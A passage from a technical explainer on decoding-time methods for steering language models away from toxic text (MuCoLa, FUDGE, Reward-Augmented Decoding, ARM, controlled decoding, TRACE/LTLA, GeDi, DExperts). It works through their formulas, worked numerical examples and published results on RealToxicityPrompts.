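$$E(y)=-\log P(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\big(f(y)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that adjusts itself. It starts at zero, and its update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(f(y)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

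With $\eta_\lambda=1$, a threshold of 0.01 and a score of 0.41, $\lambda$ grows by 0.40 at each update, so the pressure on a stubbornly toxic text keeps increasing. When the score drops below the threshold, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the generator's own preferences take over again. The user therefore chooses a threshold and doesn't have to choose a steering strength. (The actual program applies the constraint to logarithms of the classifier's probabilities and damps the changes in $\lambda$.)

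Plain gradient steps would keep arriving at much the same text. To get varied samples, the program adds random noise to every step, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics. It comes from physics, where it describes a particle that a force pulls downhill while random collisions knock it about. For the row of embeddings $\tilde e$, one step is

$$\tilde e\leftarrow\text{Proj}\Big(\tilde e-\eta\,\nabla E(\tilde e)+\sqrt{2\eta\beta}\;z\Big)$$

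where $\eta$ is the step size, $z$ is random noise from a normal distribution and $\beta$ sets how much of it to add. $\text{Proj}$ replaces each resulting vector with the nearest embedding in the generator's vocabulary, so that every position holds a real token after every step.

MuCoLa starts from random tokens and takes at most 250 steps. It lowers $\beta$ from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps and keeps it there. It stops early if the text meets the constraint and no longer changes, even with larger steps. If it doesn't stop early, it returns the most likely text that came up at least five times. If there is no such text, it starts again, and if the restarts also fail, it returns an unsteered sample from GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often this happened in the toxicity test, although any such sample could be toxic.

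The MuCoLa paper presents its outputs as true samples from the generator's distribution, which is only roughly right. In the standard theory, MuCoLa's noise produces samples in proportion to $e^{-E/\beta}$, which equals the generator's distribution only if $\beta=1$ and the penalty has vanished. At the final setting of $\beta=0.05$, a text that is twice as likely as another gets $2^{20}$ (about a million) times its weight. That is closer to searching for the single most likely text than to sampling. The theory also assumes tiny steps and no projection, so the practical effect is hard to predict, but it seems to grow with length. In a sentiment test with 50-token outputs, MuCoLa's perplexity was 15.3, compared with 36.3 for plain GPT-2, and many of its texts ended in repetition.

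### Results on 10,000 non-toxic prompts

For the toxicity test, Kumar and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) at a threshold of 0.01. Their classifier was RoBERTa-base, an encoder of about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on 160,000 toxic and 160,000 non-toxic comments from a later Jigsaw competition. It correctly classified about 93 per cent of held-out comments. They ran the standard test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and graded the outputs with Perspective API. Jigsaw has changed Perspective over the years, so the figures can be compared with each other but not with those from other papers.

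| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |

DExperts, the strongest competitor, steers with two fine-tuned language models, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text. MuCoLa did about as well as DExperts on the first measure and somewhat better on the second. If every prompt carried the same risk, MuCoLa's toxicity probability would mean that about 0.4 per cent of its continuations were toxic, compared with 2.9 per cent for plain GPT-2.

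MuCoLa's claimed advantage is fluency, because its perplexity is the closest to that of unsteered text. This is true if plain GPT-2's perplexity is 25.45, as the paper's table lists, but the caption gives 38.6, and DExperts is closest to that figure by a wide margin. The caption probably repeats a number from the sentiment experiment, where plain GPT-2 does have a perplexity of 38.6.

Human raters also compared MuCoLa with DExperts, using 200 of the prompts, two continuations per prompt from each method and three judgements per pair.

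| Question | MuCoLa preferred | DExperts preferred | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 8.5% | 9.5% | 82% |
| Closer to the topic of the prompt | 22.5% | 19% | 58.5% |
| More fluent | 22.5% | 23% | 54.5% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that MuCoLa stays closer to the topic. If there were 1,200 judgements, the difference is 42, which could be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the raters never saw unsteered text. Their judgements suggest that the two methods produce about equally toxic text, but not that either produces less toxic text than plain GPT-2. The paper relies entirely on Perspective API for that comparison.

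A smaller experiment on 100 prompts varied the threshold.

| Threshold | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.268 | 32.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.352 | 0.200 | 33.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.158 | 31.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.302 | 0.094 | 28.8 |

With so few prompts, neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart, but toxicity probability clearly falls as the threshold is tightened. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 cut toxicity probability by about two thirds with no loss of fluency, measured by perplexity. Variety fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82, measured by the proportion of distinct word pairs.

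All of these prompts are harmless, and a toxic prompt might leave few continuations that are both likely and below the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues imposed conflicting requirements in another experiment, asking for a positive text containing a typically negative word or the reverse, MuCoLa failed in about 90 per cent of cases.

### Access, vocabulary and computing cost

PPLM and MuCoLa backpropagate through the generator to follow the gradient, which requires access to the generator's parameters. PPLM also has to overwrite the generator's cache, and MuCoLa has to feed the generator vectors in place of text. Neither method therefore works with an online service that returns only text, or text with a few probabilities.

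The classifier must also be compatible with the generator. PPLM's linear layer takes the generator's own output vectors as input, so it works only with that generator, though a layer of about 1,000 parameters takes little compute to retrain. MuCoLa's classifier is a separate network, so a program would normally turn the generator's output into text, split that text into the classifier's tokens and look up their embeddings. Splitting text is a discrete operation with no gradient, so the classifier's gradient could not pass back through that step.

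Kumar and colleagues therefore removed RoBERTa's embedding table and put GPT-2 Large's in its place. The two tables use vectors of different lengths, so they added a linear layer to convert one to the other, then fine-tuned the classifier with GPT-2's table frozen. After that, the same embeddings could go into both networks. A looser match is enough for methods that work with token probabilities. If both models split text into the same tokens, a program can use the generator's probabilities as weights to average the classifier's own embeddings:

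$$\bar e=\sum_{v}p(v)\,e^{\text{classifier}}_v$$

Steering with probabilities takes more memory than steering with embeddings, because each position needs over 50,000 numbers instead of the 1,280 in one of GPT-2 Large's embeddings. On a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes, Kumar and colleagues could steer 500 tokens with embeddings but only 20 with probabilities. With either method, a ready-made classifier such as Shieldstral can't supply gradients to a generator with a different vocabulary until someone adapts and retrains it.

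Both methods are slow. For a 20-token continuation, PPLM makes 200 gradient updates, each with a forward and a backward pass, and Gehman and colleagues found that it takes about 70 times as long as plain GPT-2. MuCoLa makes up to 250 updates to the whole continuation, which Kumar and colleagues estimate takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. MuCoLa also requires the length of the continuation to be fixed in advance.

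Filtering might well take less computation than following the gradient. With a perfect filter, plain GPT-2 would need about 1.03 drafts per accepted text at the 2.9 per cent rate estimated above, and about 2.7 even on the adversarial triggers. A real classifier with a threshold as strict as 0.01 would also reject many harmless drafts, so the number of drafts needed could be far higher. Neither team tested filtering on toxicity, and it is unclear whether following the gradient justified the extra computation on texts this short.

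### How the score can fall while the text stays toxic

Write the classifier's score as $s=t+e$, where $t$ is the score that an ideal judge would give and $e$ is the classifier's error. The gradient is then

$$\nabla s=\nabla t+\nabla e$$

A gradient method can't distinguish a step that makes the text milder from one that exploits one of the classifier's mistakes, so it takes whichever lowers the score faster. It can therefore move towards those mistakes, whereas a filter encounters them only in texts that the generator happens to write.

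A classifier learns from real comments, so its scores can be arbitrary for blends of words or for vectors that match no word. Kumar and colleagues saw this in early experiments without the projection step, when most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text. PPLM's fluency terms are meant to prevent this, but the method has another weakness. Its classifier works on vectors that the edited cache has already altered, so the score can improve through those vectors even if the choice of words barely changes.

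Projection and fluency terms don't help when the classifier misjudges a fluent sentence. Replacing "My neighbour is an idiot" with "My neighbour is no great thinker" keeps the insult, but a classifier trained on blunt talk-page abuse might score it as harmless. The new sentence is also likely enough under the generator and contains only real words. The natural check is to have people read the steered text and compare their judgements with the classifier's. The PPLM trigger test comes closest to this, and it shows that the gradient steps removed toxicity that people could recognise, at least from output that was flagrantly racist to begin with.

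The threshold experiment offers indirect evidence about MuCoLa. At a threshold of 0.5, the steering classifier scored every text that met the constraint at 0.5 or below, but Perspective API scored at least one continuation above 0.5 for about 27 per cent of the prompts. At a threshold of 0.01, the figure was still 9 per cent. Some of these texts may be unsteered fallbacks, and Perspective also makes mistakes. The steering classifier accepted the rest, but Perspective scored them as toxic.

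The sentiment experiments show more directly how a gain can depend on the classifier. Kumar and colleagues steered towards positive text with a classifier trained on film reviews, then graded the results with three others. A grader trained on the same film reviews classified 84.6 per cent of the texts as positive, up from 46.7 per cent without steering. For one trained on Yelp reviews, which cover many kinds of business, the figure rose from 47.7 to 77.5 per cent. For the third, trained on 15 different sentiment datasets, it rose from 61.3 to 88.0 per cent. Most of the improvement carried over to the other graders, but part of it appeared only with the grader trained on the same data. When the text had to satisfy two classifiers at once, one trained on film reviews and one on Yelp reviews, the three figures rose to 93.7, 91.0 and 96.0 per cent. A text that exploits one classifier's mistake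 is less likely to pass a second classifier trained on different data, but Kumar and colleagues used only one classifier for toxicity.

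## FUDGE and Reward-Augmented Decoding: scoring each possible next word

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), from 2021, and Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), from 2023, append each likely next token to the prefix, run the classifier on the results and raise the probability of the tokens that score well. Both depend on a classifier that can score an unfinished sentence reliably. They need only the generator's logits, whereas PPLM and MuCoLa need access to its parameters.

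### Training on prefixes

Labelled datasets have one label per text, but FUDGE needs a score for every prefix. Yang and Klein split each text of $n$ tokens into $n$ training examples, one per prefix, and give each the label of the whole text. If raters marked "You played well today, you cheating rat" as toxic, then "You played well" becomes an example of toxic text. The same prefix also appears with the opposite label, because other comments begin with those words and end kindly. Training therefore moves a prefix's score towards the fraction of texts with similar openings that are toxic, so the score estimates how likely the full text is to be toxic.

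A forecast can favour a word because of the words likely to follow it. When Yang and Klein steered GPT-2 towards a list of words about space, one text mentioned a "mysterious ship". "Ship" wasn't on the list, but it led easily to "Earth", which was.

For their couplet experiment, Yang and Klein used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary of the text. They trained these on ten million texts sampled from the same GPT-2 they later steered. With FUDGE, 44 per cent of the second lines had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence, compared with 21 per cent for a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and zero for both PPLM and unsteered GPT-2. Their other two experiments tested control of topic and of formality in translation, so the evidence on toxicity comes from later work by other teams.

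### One step in numbers

To choose a token, the program applies Bayes' rule in logarithms, adding the log of the non-toxicity score to each candidate's logit:

$$z'(v)=z(v)+\lambda\log P(a\mid x,v)$$

Here $x$ is the prefix, $v$ is the candidate word, $\lambda$ is the steering strength, and $a$ still means "non-toxic". Suppose three words can come next.

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Non-toxicity score | Added to logit at strength 1 | Steered, strength 1 | Steered, strength 2 |
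|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Word A drops from the most likely candidate to the least likely. Doubling the strength cuts A's probability by almost another factor of four but hardly changes the odds between B and C, because their scores are similar.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

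Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, kept this basic procedure but used a stronger classifier and a different formula. Their classifier, which they call a reward model, is GPT-2 Small with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. They fine-tuned it on two million comments from a later Jigsaw dataset, whose toxicity labels can take any value between 0 and 1. The loss covers every prefix and gives more weight to longer ones:

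$$L=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l}t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

In this formula, $l$ is the length of the comment, $r_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens, and $\hat r$ is the label of the whole comment. In a 20-token comment, the last prefix carries 9.5 per cent of the weight and the first only 0.5 per cent. This makes sense because a single opening word gives little indication of how the comment will end.

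During generation, RAD keeps the $k$ most likely tokens (20 or 50 in the experiments) and samples from

$$\text{softmax}(z+\beta\rho)$$

where $\rho$ holds the candidates' rewards, here their predicted non-toxicity, and $\beta$ is the steering strength. RAD therefore multiplies a candidate's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, while FUDGE multiplies it by $\rho^{\lambda}$. As a result, RAD responds to the difference between two scores and FUDGE to their ratio. The next table shows how strongly each rule favours the milder of two candidates.

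| Non-toxicity scores | FUDGE, strength 1 | FUDGE, strength 9 | RAD, strength 10 | RAD, strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 1.1 times | 2.4 times | 2.5 times | 8,100 times |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 times | 512 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |

At high strength, RAD strongly favours the mildest word even when every candidate is harmless. FUDGE has little effect in that case, but it responds strongly to tiny differences between candidates that all score as toxic.

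### Why caching makes it cheap

Generating a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates at each step requires 400 scores. If the reward model had to reprocess the whole continuation for each score, it would process 4,200 tokens, not counting the prompt. RAD's reward model, GPT-2, processes text only from left to right, so RAD can cache the vectors of earlier tokens and compute only the new one for each candidate, which reduces the total to 400. An encoder such as RoBERTa can't reuse earlier vectors, because every added token changes the vectors for the whole text.

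Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD with 20 candidates takes 3.4 times as much computation as unsteered generation on GPT-2 Large. On LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, it takes only 1.03 times as much, because the reward model stays the same size while the generator grows. These are counts of arithmetic operations, and real running times can be worse. For example, their figure of 4 times for PPLM assumes one gradient update per token, but the original toxicity test used ten. The cache also takes up memory for each candidate, which reduces the number of texts a processor can generate at once.

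### Detoxification results

Deng and Raffel ran the standard test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and graded the output with the Perspective API in May and June 2023. The RAD rows use 20 candidates.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| RAD, strength 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
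| RAD, strength 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| RAD, strength 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| Quark (retrains the generator) | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Toxicity falls steadily as the steering strength increases, and fluency and variety decline only slightly until the strength reaches about 100. At that setting, one prompt in 200 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, compared with one in four for plain GPT-2.

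The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because Deng and Raffel took many of the baseline results from earlier papers. GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text has a perplexity of 31.21 both in their table and in the one by Kumar and colleagues, but plain GPT-2 Large has 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's table and 25.45 in the other. The two papers probably sampled text differently. Deng and Raffel kept only the 20 most likely tokens, which makes text more predictable. When they allowed 50, RAD's perplexity at strength 10 rose from 12.54 to 16.86 with almost the same toxicity. Much of RAD's apparent advantage in fluency over DExperts may therefore come from the 20-token limit. The Quark figures come from an older version of Perspective API, because Quark trains on that scorer and would have turned out differently with a newer one.

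The same reward model also steered four LLaMA models, with weaker results. On LLaMA 65B, a steering strength of 100 reduced toxicity probability from 0.215 to 0.081. Even a strength of 500 only reduced it to 0.019, while perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64. Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is LLaMA's tokenizer, which splits text differently from GPT-2's, so the reward model can receive combinations of word fragments that were rare in its training data. They recommend using a small model from the generator's own family as the reward model. The evidence that RAD adds very little computation to large generators therefore comes from an experiment in which it also worked less well.

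### One pass for all candidates

RAD still runs the reward model once per candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, replaced these runs with a single one. Their autoregressive reward model (ARM, which they also call RAD-Q) reads only the prefix and produces a vector $h(x)$. It then scores every token in the vocabulary at once:

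$$\hat r(v\mid x)=\langle h(x),w\rangle+\langle h(x),W e(v)\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The first term is a score for the prefix, and the second is the change that token $v$ would bring, where $e(v)$ is the token's embedding and $w$ and $W$ are learned weights. Scoring tokens this way would reduce the computation for GPT-2 Large from 3.4 times to less than 1.2 times that of plain generation, using Deng and Raffel's counting method.

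But ARM is less flexible than RAD. Each method's scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. RAD can set each score separately because the candidate token passes through all the layers of the reward model. In ARM, every row is a mixture of at most $d$ fixed patterns, where $d$ is the length of the vector $h(x)$, 768 for a model of GPT-2 Small's size. Troshin and colleagues show that this can fail for rules that depend closely on context. For example, if a list allows some combinations of first name and surname and blocks others, each first name may need its own pattern, so a long enough list can require more than $d$ patterns.

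Toxicity scores don't seem to require that many patterns, at least in the available data. Troshin and colleagues could reproduce the scores RAD had learned with fewer than $d$ patterns. The Jigsaw training labels needed fewer than 256 if the average squared error could be as large as 0.001. The researchers then trained ARM to imitate RAD's scores, and report that it matched RAD on detoxification and sentiment. These results may partly reflect how sparse the labels are. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so there is little evidence of how a word's score changes with context.

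*GenARM* (2024) uses a related design called an "autoregressive reward model", which is a language model trained on human preferences. The model's log-probability for each next token is the reward, and scoring also takes one pass per token. A small model of this type can guide a larger one. *UniARM* (2026) extends the approach to several preferences at once.

### What a score for a prefix means

The main objection to all these methods is that toxicity is a property of complete texts. A classifier trained only on complete comments scores a prefix as if the writer had stopped there.

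A perfect judge of complete texts wouldn't solve the problem either. The score that Bayes' rule requires is an average over everything the generator might write next:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

where $y$ runs over all possible continuations. If one generator ends a certain sentence abusively three times in ten, the correct non-toxicity score for its opening is 0.7. For a more polite generator that does so one time in twenty, it is 0.95. The prefix and the judge are the same in both cases, so no classifier can find the right score from the text alone.

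Training on prefixes answers part of this objection, because the score then predicts how a text will continue. But it predicts how the people or model that produced the training texts would continue it. FUDGE's couplet classifiers answer the objection fully because they were trained on the generator's own text. RAD's reward model was trained on online comments, so it predicts how a commenter would continue the text.

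Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) give this approach a theoretical basis in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the finished text if the generator writes the rest by itself. They then look for the next-token probabilities that best balance high value against low KL divergence from the generator's own probabilities. The solution multiplies the generator's probability for each token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value after adding that token. This is RAD's formula with the true value in place of the reward model's score. They also prove that FUDGE's training method, with squared error as the loss, trains the classifier toward the correct values as long as the training texts are samples from the generator. The proof therefore covers the couplet classifiers but not a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments.

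Their other training method, CD-Q, can use existing texts. It relies on the fact that a prefix's value must equal the average value after the next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. In the three-word example, if the non-toxicity scores are correct, the value of the prefix is

$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.9+0.2\times0.8=0.53$$

Training adjusts the model until its value for each prefix agrees in this way with its values for the possible next steps. The reward for the finished text sets the final value, and repeated adjustments carry that information back to earlier prefixes. The training texts can come from any source, but training requires the generator's next-token probabilities at each position.

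Mudgal and colleagues also use the values to choose text a few tokens at a time. The generator writes several versions of the next few tokens, and the program keeps the highest-valued one and continues from there. They report that this can match the reward from picking the best of several complete drafts, while using up to ten times fewer samples. Their experiments measured reply length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summary quality, so we can't tell from them how much the approach would help on RealToxicityPrompts.

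A value model can be hard to train even when the score it should learn is well defined. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) used a value model called RE-Control as a baseline, with an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the generator. RE-Control trained well for translation but not on a standard dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies.

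### Computing the future instead of learning it

With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens, too many to add up. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces the generator, for the forecast only, with a simpler model for which the sum can be computed without going through every continuation. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain this method in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* and improve on it with their own, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead).

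The simple model is a hidden Markov model. At each position it is in one of a few thousand hidden states. The state determines the probabilities of the next token and of the next state, and nothing else about the earlier text matters. Steering then works as follows:

1. Before any steering, the team samples texts from the generator (ten million for LTLA) and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them.
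2. They fit a toxicity classifier of a very simple form. Each token $v$ has a weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights.
3. The program works backwards from the end of the text and fills in a table. The entry $b_n(s)$ is the expected product of the weights of the last $n$ tokens if the first of them comes from state $s$.
4. During generation, the program estimates which state the model would be in after each candidate token. It averages the table entries accordingly and multiplies the result by the candidate's own weight.
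5. It multiplies this forecast by the generator's probability, as FUDGE does.

The table follows from one rule:

$$b_n(s)=m(s)\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s)\,b_{n-1}(s'),\qquad b_0=1$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average weight of the tokens that state $s$ produces, and $q(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. For example, an invented model might have two states, "calm" and "hostile", with average token weights of 1.0 and 0.8. When calm, it stays calm with probability 0.9, and when hostile, it stays hostile with probability 0.7.

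| Tokens left | Forecast from "calm" | Forecast from "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Computing each row requires only the row before it, so computation grows linearly with the length of the text, even though the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. The forecast for the three tokens after a candidate word is 0.92 if the word leaves the model in the calm state with probability 0.9, and 0.69 if that probability is 0.2.

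A hidden Markov model retains very little information about the preceding text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared the openings "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". The model's predictions for the next word were nearly identical, although "season" and "game" are much more likely for a coach. LTLA therefore uses a single linear layer to convert the vector that the generator has already computed for the prefix into probabilities for the hidden states. The table of forecasts is the same for every prefix, so the program still computes it only once. Decoding takes 14% longer than without steering.

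On GPT-2 Large, TRACE reduced toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.016 and LTLA reduced it to 0.015, though Perspective API provided both the classifier's training scores and the final evaluation. The better forecasts made almost no difference to toxicity, which suggests that the weak point is more likely the classifier than the hidden Markov model. Because the classifier gives each token a fixed weight, it can't distinguish "kill" in "kill time" from "kill" in a threat, and it gives good scores to insults made of harmless words. TRACE and LTLA address the objection about prefixes by computing the sum exactly, but only for a simplified generator and a classifier that is essentially a weighted list of toxic words.

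### The sweep of FUDGE strengths

In 2025, Cardei and colleagues used FUDGE as a baseline and reported the most discouraging result for this family of methods. They trained an LSTM on Jigsaw comments to predict toxicity from prefixes and used it to steer the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They tried every whole-number steering strength from 1 to 9 on 1,000 samples with toxic prompts. Their fine-tuned GPT-Neo classifier measured violation rates, and a large language model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

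| Strength | Violations at threshold 0.25 | Violations at threshold 0.50 | Mean perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.2% | 21.6% | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 20.0% | 20.3 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 33.1% | 20.7% | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 31.7% | 21.6% | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| 7 | 32.5% | 20.3% | 75.2 | 38.8 |
| 9 | 30.6% | 19.6% | 81.8 | 38.9 |

The violation rate at threshold 0.25 stayed between 30.6 and 33.5 per cent across all nine settings. With 1,000 samples, the margin of error for each figure is about three percentage points, so FUDGE may have had no effect on toxicity. Mean perplexity rose from 20 to 82. On the same test, PPLM halved the violation rate to 16.1 per cent, but coherence dropped to 18.9.

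Median perplexity rose only from 17.96 without steering to 19.22 at strength 9, so the typical text was about as predictable as before, and a minority of extremely improbable texts pulled up the mean. FUDGE's formula may explain this. Even strength 9 changes little when all the candidates have non-toxicity scores close to 1, but when all the scores are close to 0, it magnifies tiny differences that may be noise, and the program can end up choosing strange words.

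Toxic prompts make the second situation likely. FUDGE's training gives every prefix the label of the whole text. Once a comment contains a slur, that label is almost always "toxic" regardless of what follows, so the correct forecast of non-toxic text is near zero for every candidate word. If the LSTM received the prompt along with the continuation, as it would in FUDGE's usual procedure, its scores gave little basis for choosing one word over another. Toxic prompts are also harder in general. In *From Chaos to Cure*, Shang, Cheng and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.58 for GPT-2 XL on one set of prompts and 0.92 on a more toxic set. They therefore train their correcting model to clean up the prompt before it revises the response.

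Other results suggest that the basic method is sound. In the same paper, Cardei and colleagues used FUDGE to steer a generator of chemical formulas towards molecules that are easy to make. At strength 7, the share of valid molecules that broke the strictest limit fell from 91.6 to 11.1 per cent, as measured by a separate program. That generator has a vocabulary of about 40 symbols, which makes the task much easier than steering prose. RAD also scores candidates one at a time, and it nearly eliminated toxic continuations by Perspective API's measure. Its reward model, GPT-2 Small, also learned from online comments, so the mismatch between commenters and generator can't by itself explain why the LSTM failed. But GPT-2 Small had learned from a large amount of web text before its fine-tuning, and it was fine-tuned on far more labelled comments than the first Jigsaw dataset contains.

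RAD's test differed from the sweep in too many ways to settle the question. It used harmless prompts, a larger generator, continuations of 20 tokens instead of 100, another grader and a different formula. Cardei and colleagues don't report how accurate their LSTM was, and nobody has repeated their test with FUDGE's formula and a stronger classifier. The sweep is good evidence against using that LSTM on toxic prompts, but weak evidence against scoring candidates in general. It does show that raising the steering strength can't make up for a poor classifier, because doing so multiplies the classifier's errors too.

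### Scoring each token in order to stop

A classifier that can score unfinished text can also be used to stop generation instead of changing the generator's probabilities. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Qwen Team released in 2025, checks each token as the generator produces it, so a program can stop the text as soon as it becomes unsafe. This requires one score per token written instead of one per candidate. It also avoids part of the problem with prefixes, because whether the text so far is already harmful doesn't depend on how the generator would continue.

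A guard's mistakes do more harm, however. When FUDGE or RAD misjudges a harmless word, the generator usually produces a different word and continues, but a guard that makes the same mistake ends the reply. The risk of wrongly ending a reply also grows with its length. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 18 per cent of harmless 200-token replies.

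## GeDi and DExperts: pairs of small language models used as the classifier

FUDGE and Reward-Augmented Decoding run a classifier once for every candidate word, because a binary classifier returns a single number for each text. A language model returns a number for every possible next word in one run, so GeDi ("generative discriminator", 2020) and DExperts ("decoding-time experts", 2021) build the classifier from two language models, one that tends to produce harmless text and one that tends to produce toxic text.

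### Two generators as one classifier

Suppose a team trains one language model on harmless comments and another on toxic ones. For any text $x$, the first gives a probability $P^{+}(x)$ and the second $P^{-}(x)$. Both numbers are tiny for a text of any length, but their ratio shows which class the text fits better. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into odds:

$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(\bar a\mid x)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(\bar a)}\times\frac{P^{+}(x)}{P^{-}(x)}$$

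Here $a$ means "non-toxic" and $\bar a$ means "toxic". If 10 per cent of comments are toxic and a comment is 100 times as likely under the non-toxic model as under the toxic one, the odds that it is non-toxic are 9 × 100, or 900 to 1. Researchers call a classifier built this way generative. The binary classifiers described so far are discriminative, which means they learn to predict the label directly and can't write text.

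The formula works equally well for a prefix, because a language model computes a text's probability token by token. The result is the probability that a comment beginning with that prefix is harmless, which FUDGE has to learn from specially labelled prefixes. As with Reward-Augmented Decoding, though, this probability assumes that a commenter, not the generator, writes the rest of the text.

### GeDi: scoring the whole vocabulary at once

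Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use one network for both roles in *GeDi*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Jigsaw comments, putting before each comment a control code, a word that gives its class. Given the harmless or toxic code, the network predicts comments of that class.

If $x$ is the prefix and $v$ a candidate for the next token, the odds after adding $v$ are

$$\frac{P(a\mid x,v)}{P(\bar a\mid x,v)}=\frac{P(a)\,P^{+}(x)}{P(\bar a)\,P^{-}(x)}\times\frac{P^{+}(v\mid x)}{P^{-}(v\mid x)}$$

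The first factor is the same for every candidate, and the program keeps it as a running total. The second comes from the network's ordinary next-token probabilities, which cover the entire vocabulary. The program runs the network once with each code and can process both versions in one batch.

The next table uses invented probabilities for the prefix "My neighbour is a", with even odds before the new word.

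| Next word | Probability with harmless code | Probability with toxic code | Ratio | Probability of "non-toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| teacher | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| bit | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Over a long text, these ratios multiply into extreme odds. If each of 20 tokens is only 1.25 times as likely in toxic comments, the odds shift by a factor of 87, and the class probability stays near 0 or 1. GeDi therefore adjusts for length by taking the $t$-th root of the probability of a text of $t$ tokens (training also adjusts a scale factor). This dilutes the effect of each new word. At the twentieth token, with a scale of 1, a word with a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by only $10^{1/20}$, or 1.12. To compensate, GeDi steers strongly, multiplying the generator's probability by the class probability raised to a recommended power of 30. Starting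 from even odds, the probability of the word with a ratio of 10 then rises about fivefold relative to that of a neutral word.

The training loss in the 2020 version has two parts:

$$L=\lambda L_{g}+(1-\lambda)L_{d},\qquad \lambda=0.6$$

$L_g$ is the usual language-model loss, the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},\text{code})$ with the correct code placed before the comment. A network can reduce it greatly by learning how comments are written in general, since most words are about equally likely in both classes. $L_d$ is the cross-entropy of the class probability that Bayes' rule gives for the whole comment, so it falls only if the two codes lead to different predictions. The version published in 2021 does not use this combined loss, which suggests that the plain language-model loss was enough.

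Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In a small test with human raters, the steered text was significantly less toxic and no worse in linguistic quality. DExperts later tested the same released network on a much larger set of prompts, with less favourable results for fluency.

### DExperts: adding the difference between two sets of logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skip the class probability. They fine-tune two separate models, an expert on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert on toxic ones. At each step, all three models read the same prefix, and the program combines their logits:

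$$z'(v)=z(v)+\alpha\,\big(z^{+}(v)-z^{-}(v)\big)$$

The generator's logit is $z$, the expert's is $z^{+}$, the anti-expert's is $z^{-}$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, set to 2 in the toxicity tests. The calculation below uses the same three words, again with invented numbers.

| Next word | Generator | Expert | Anti-expert | Difference | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
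|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
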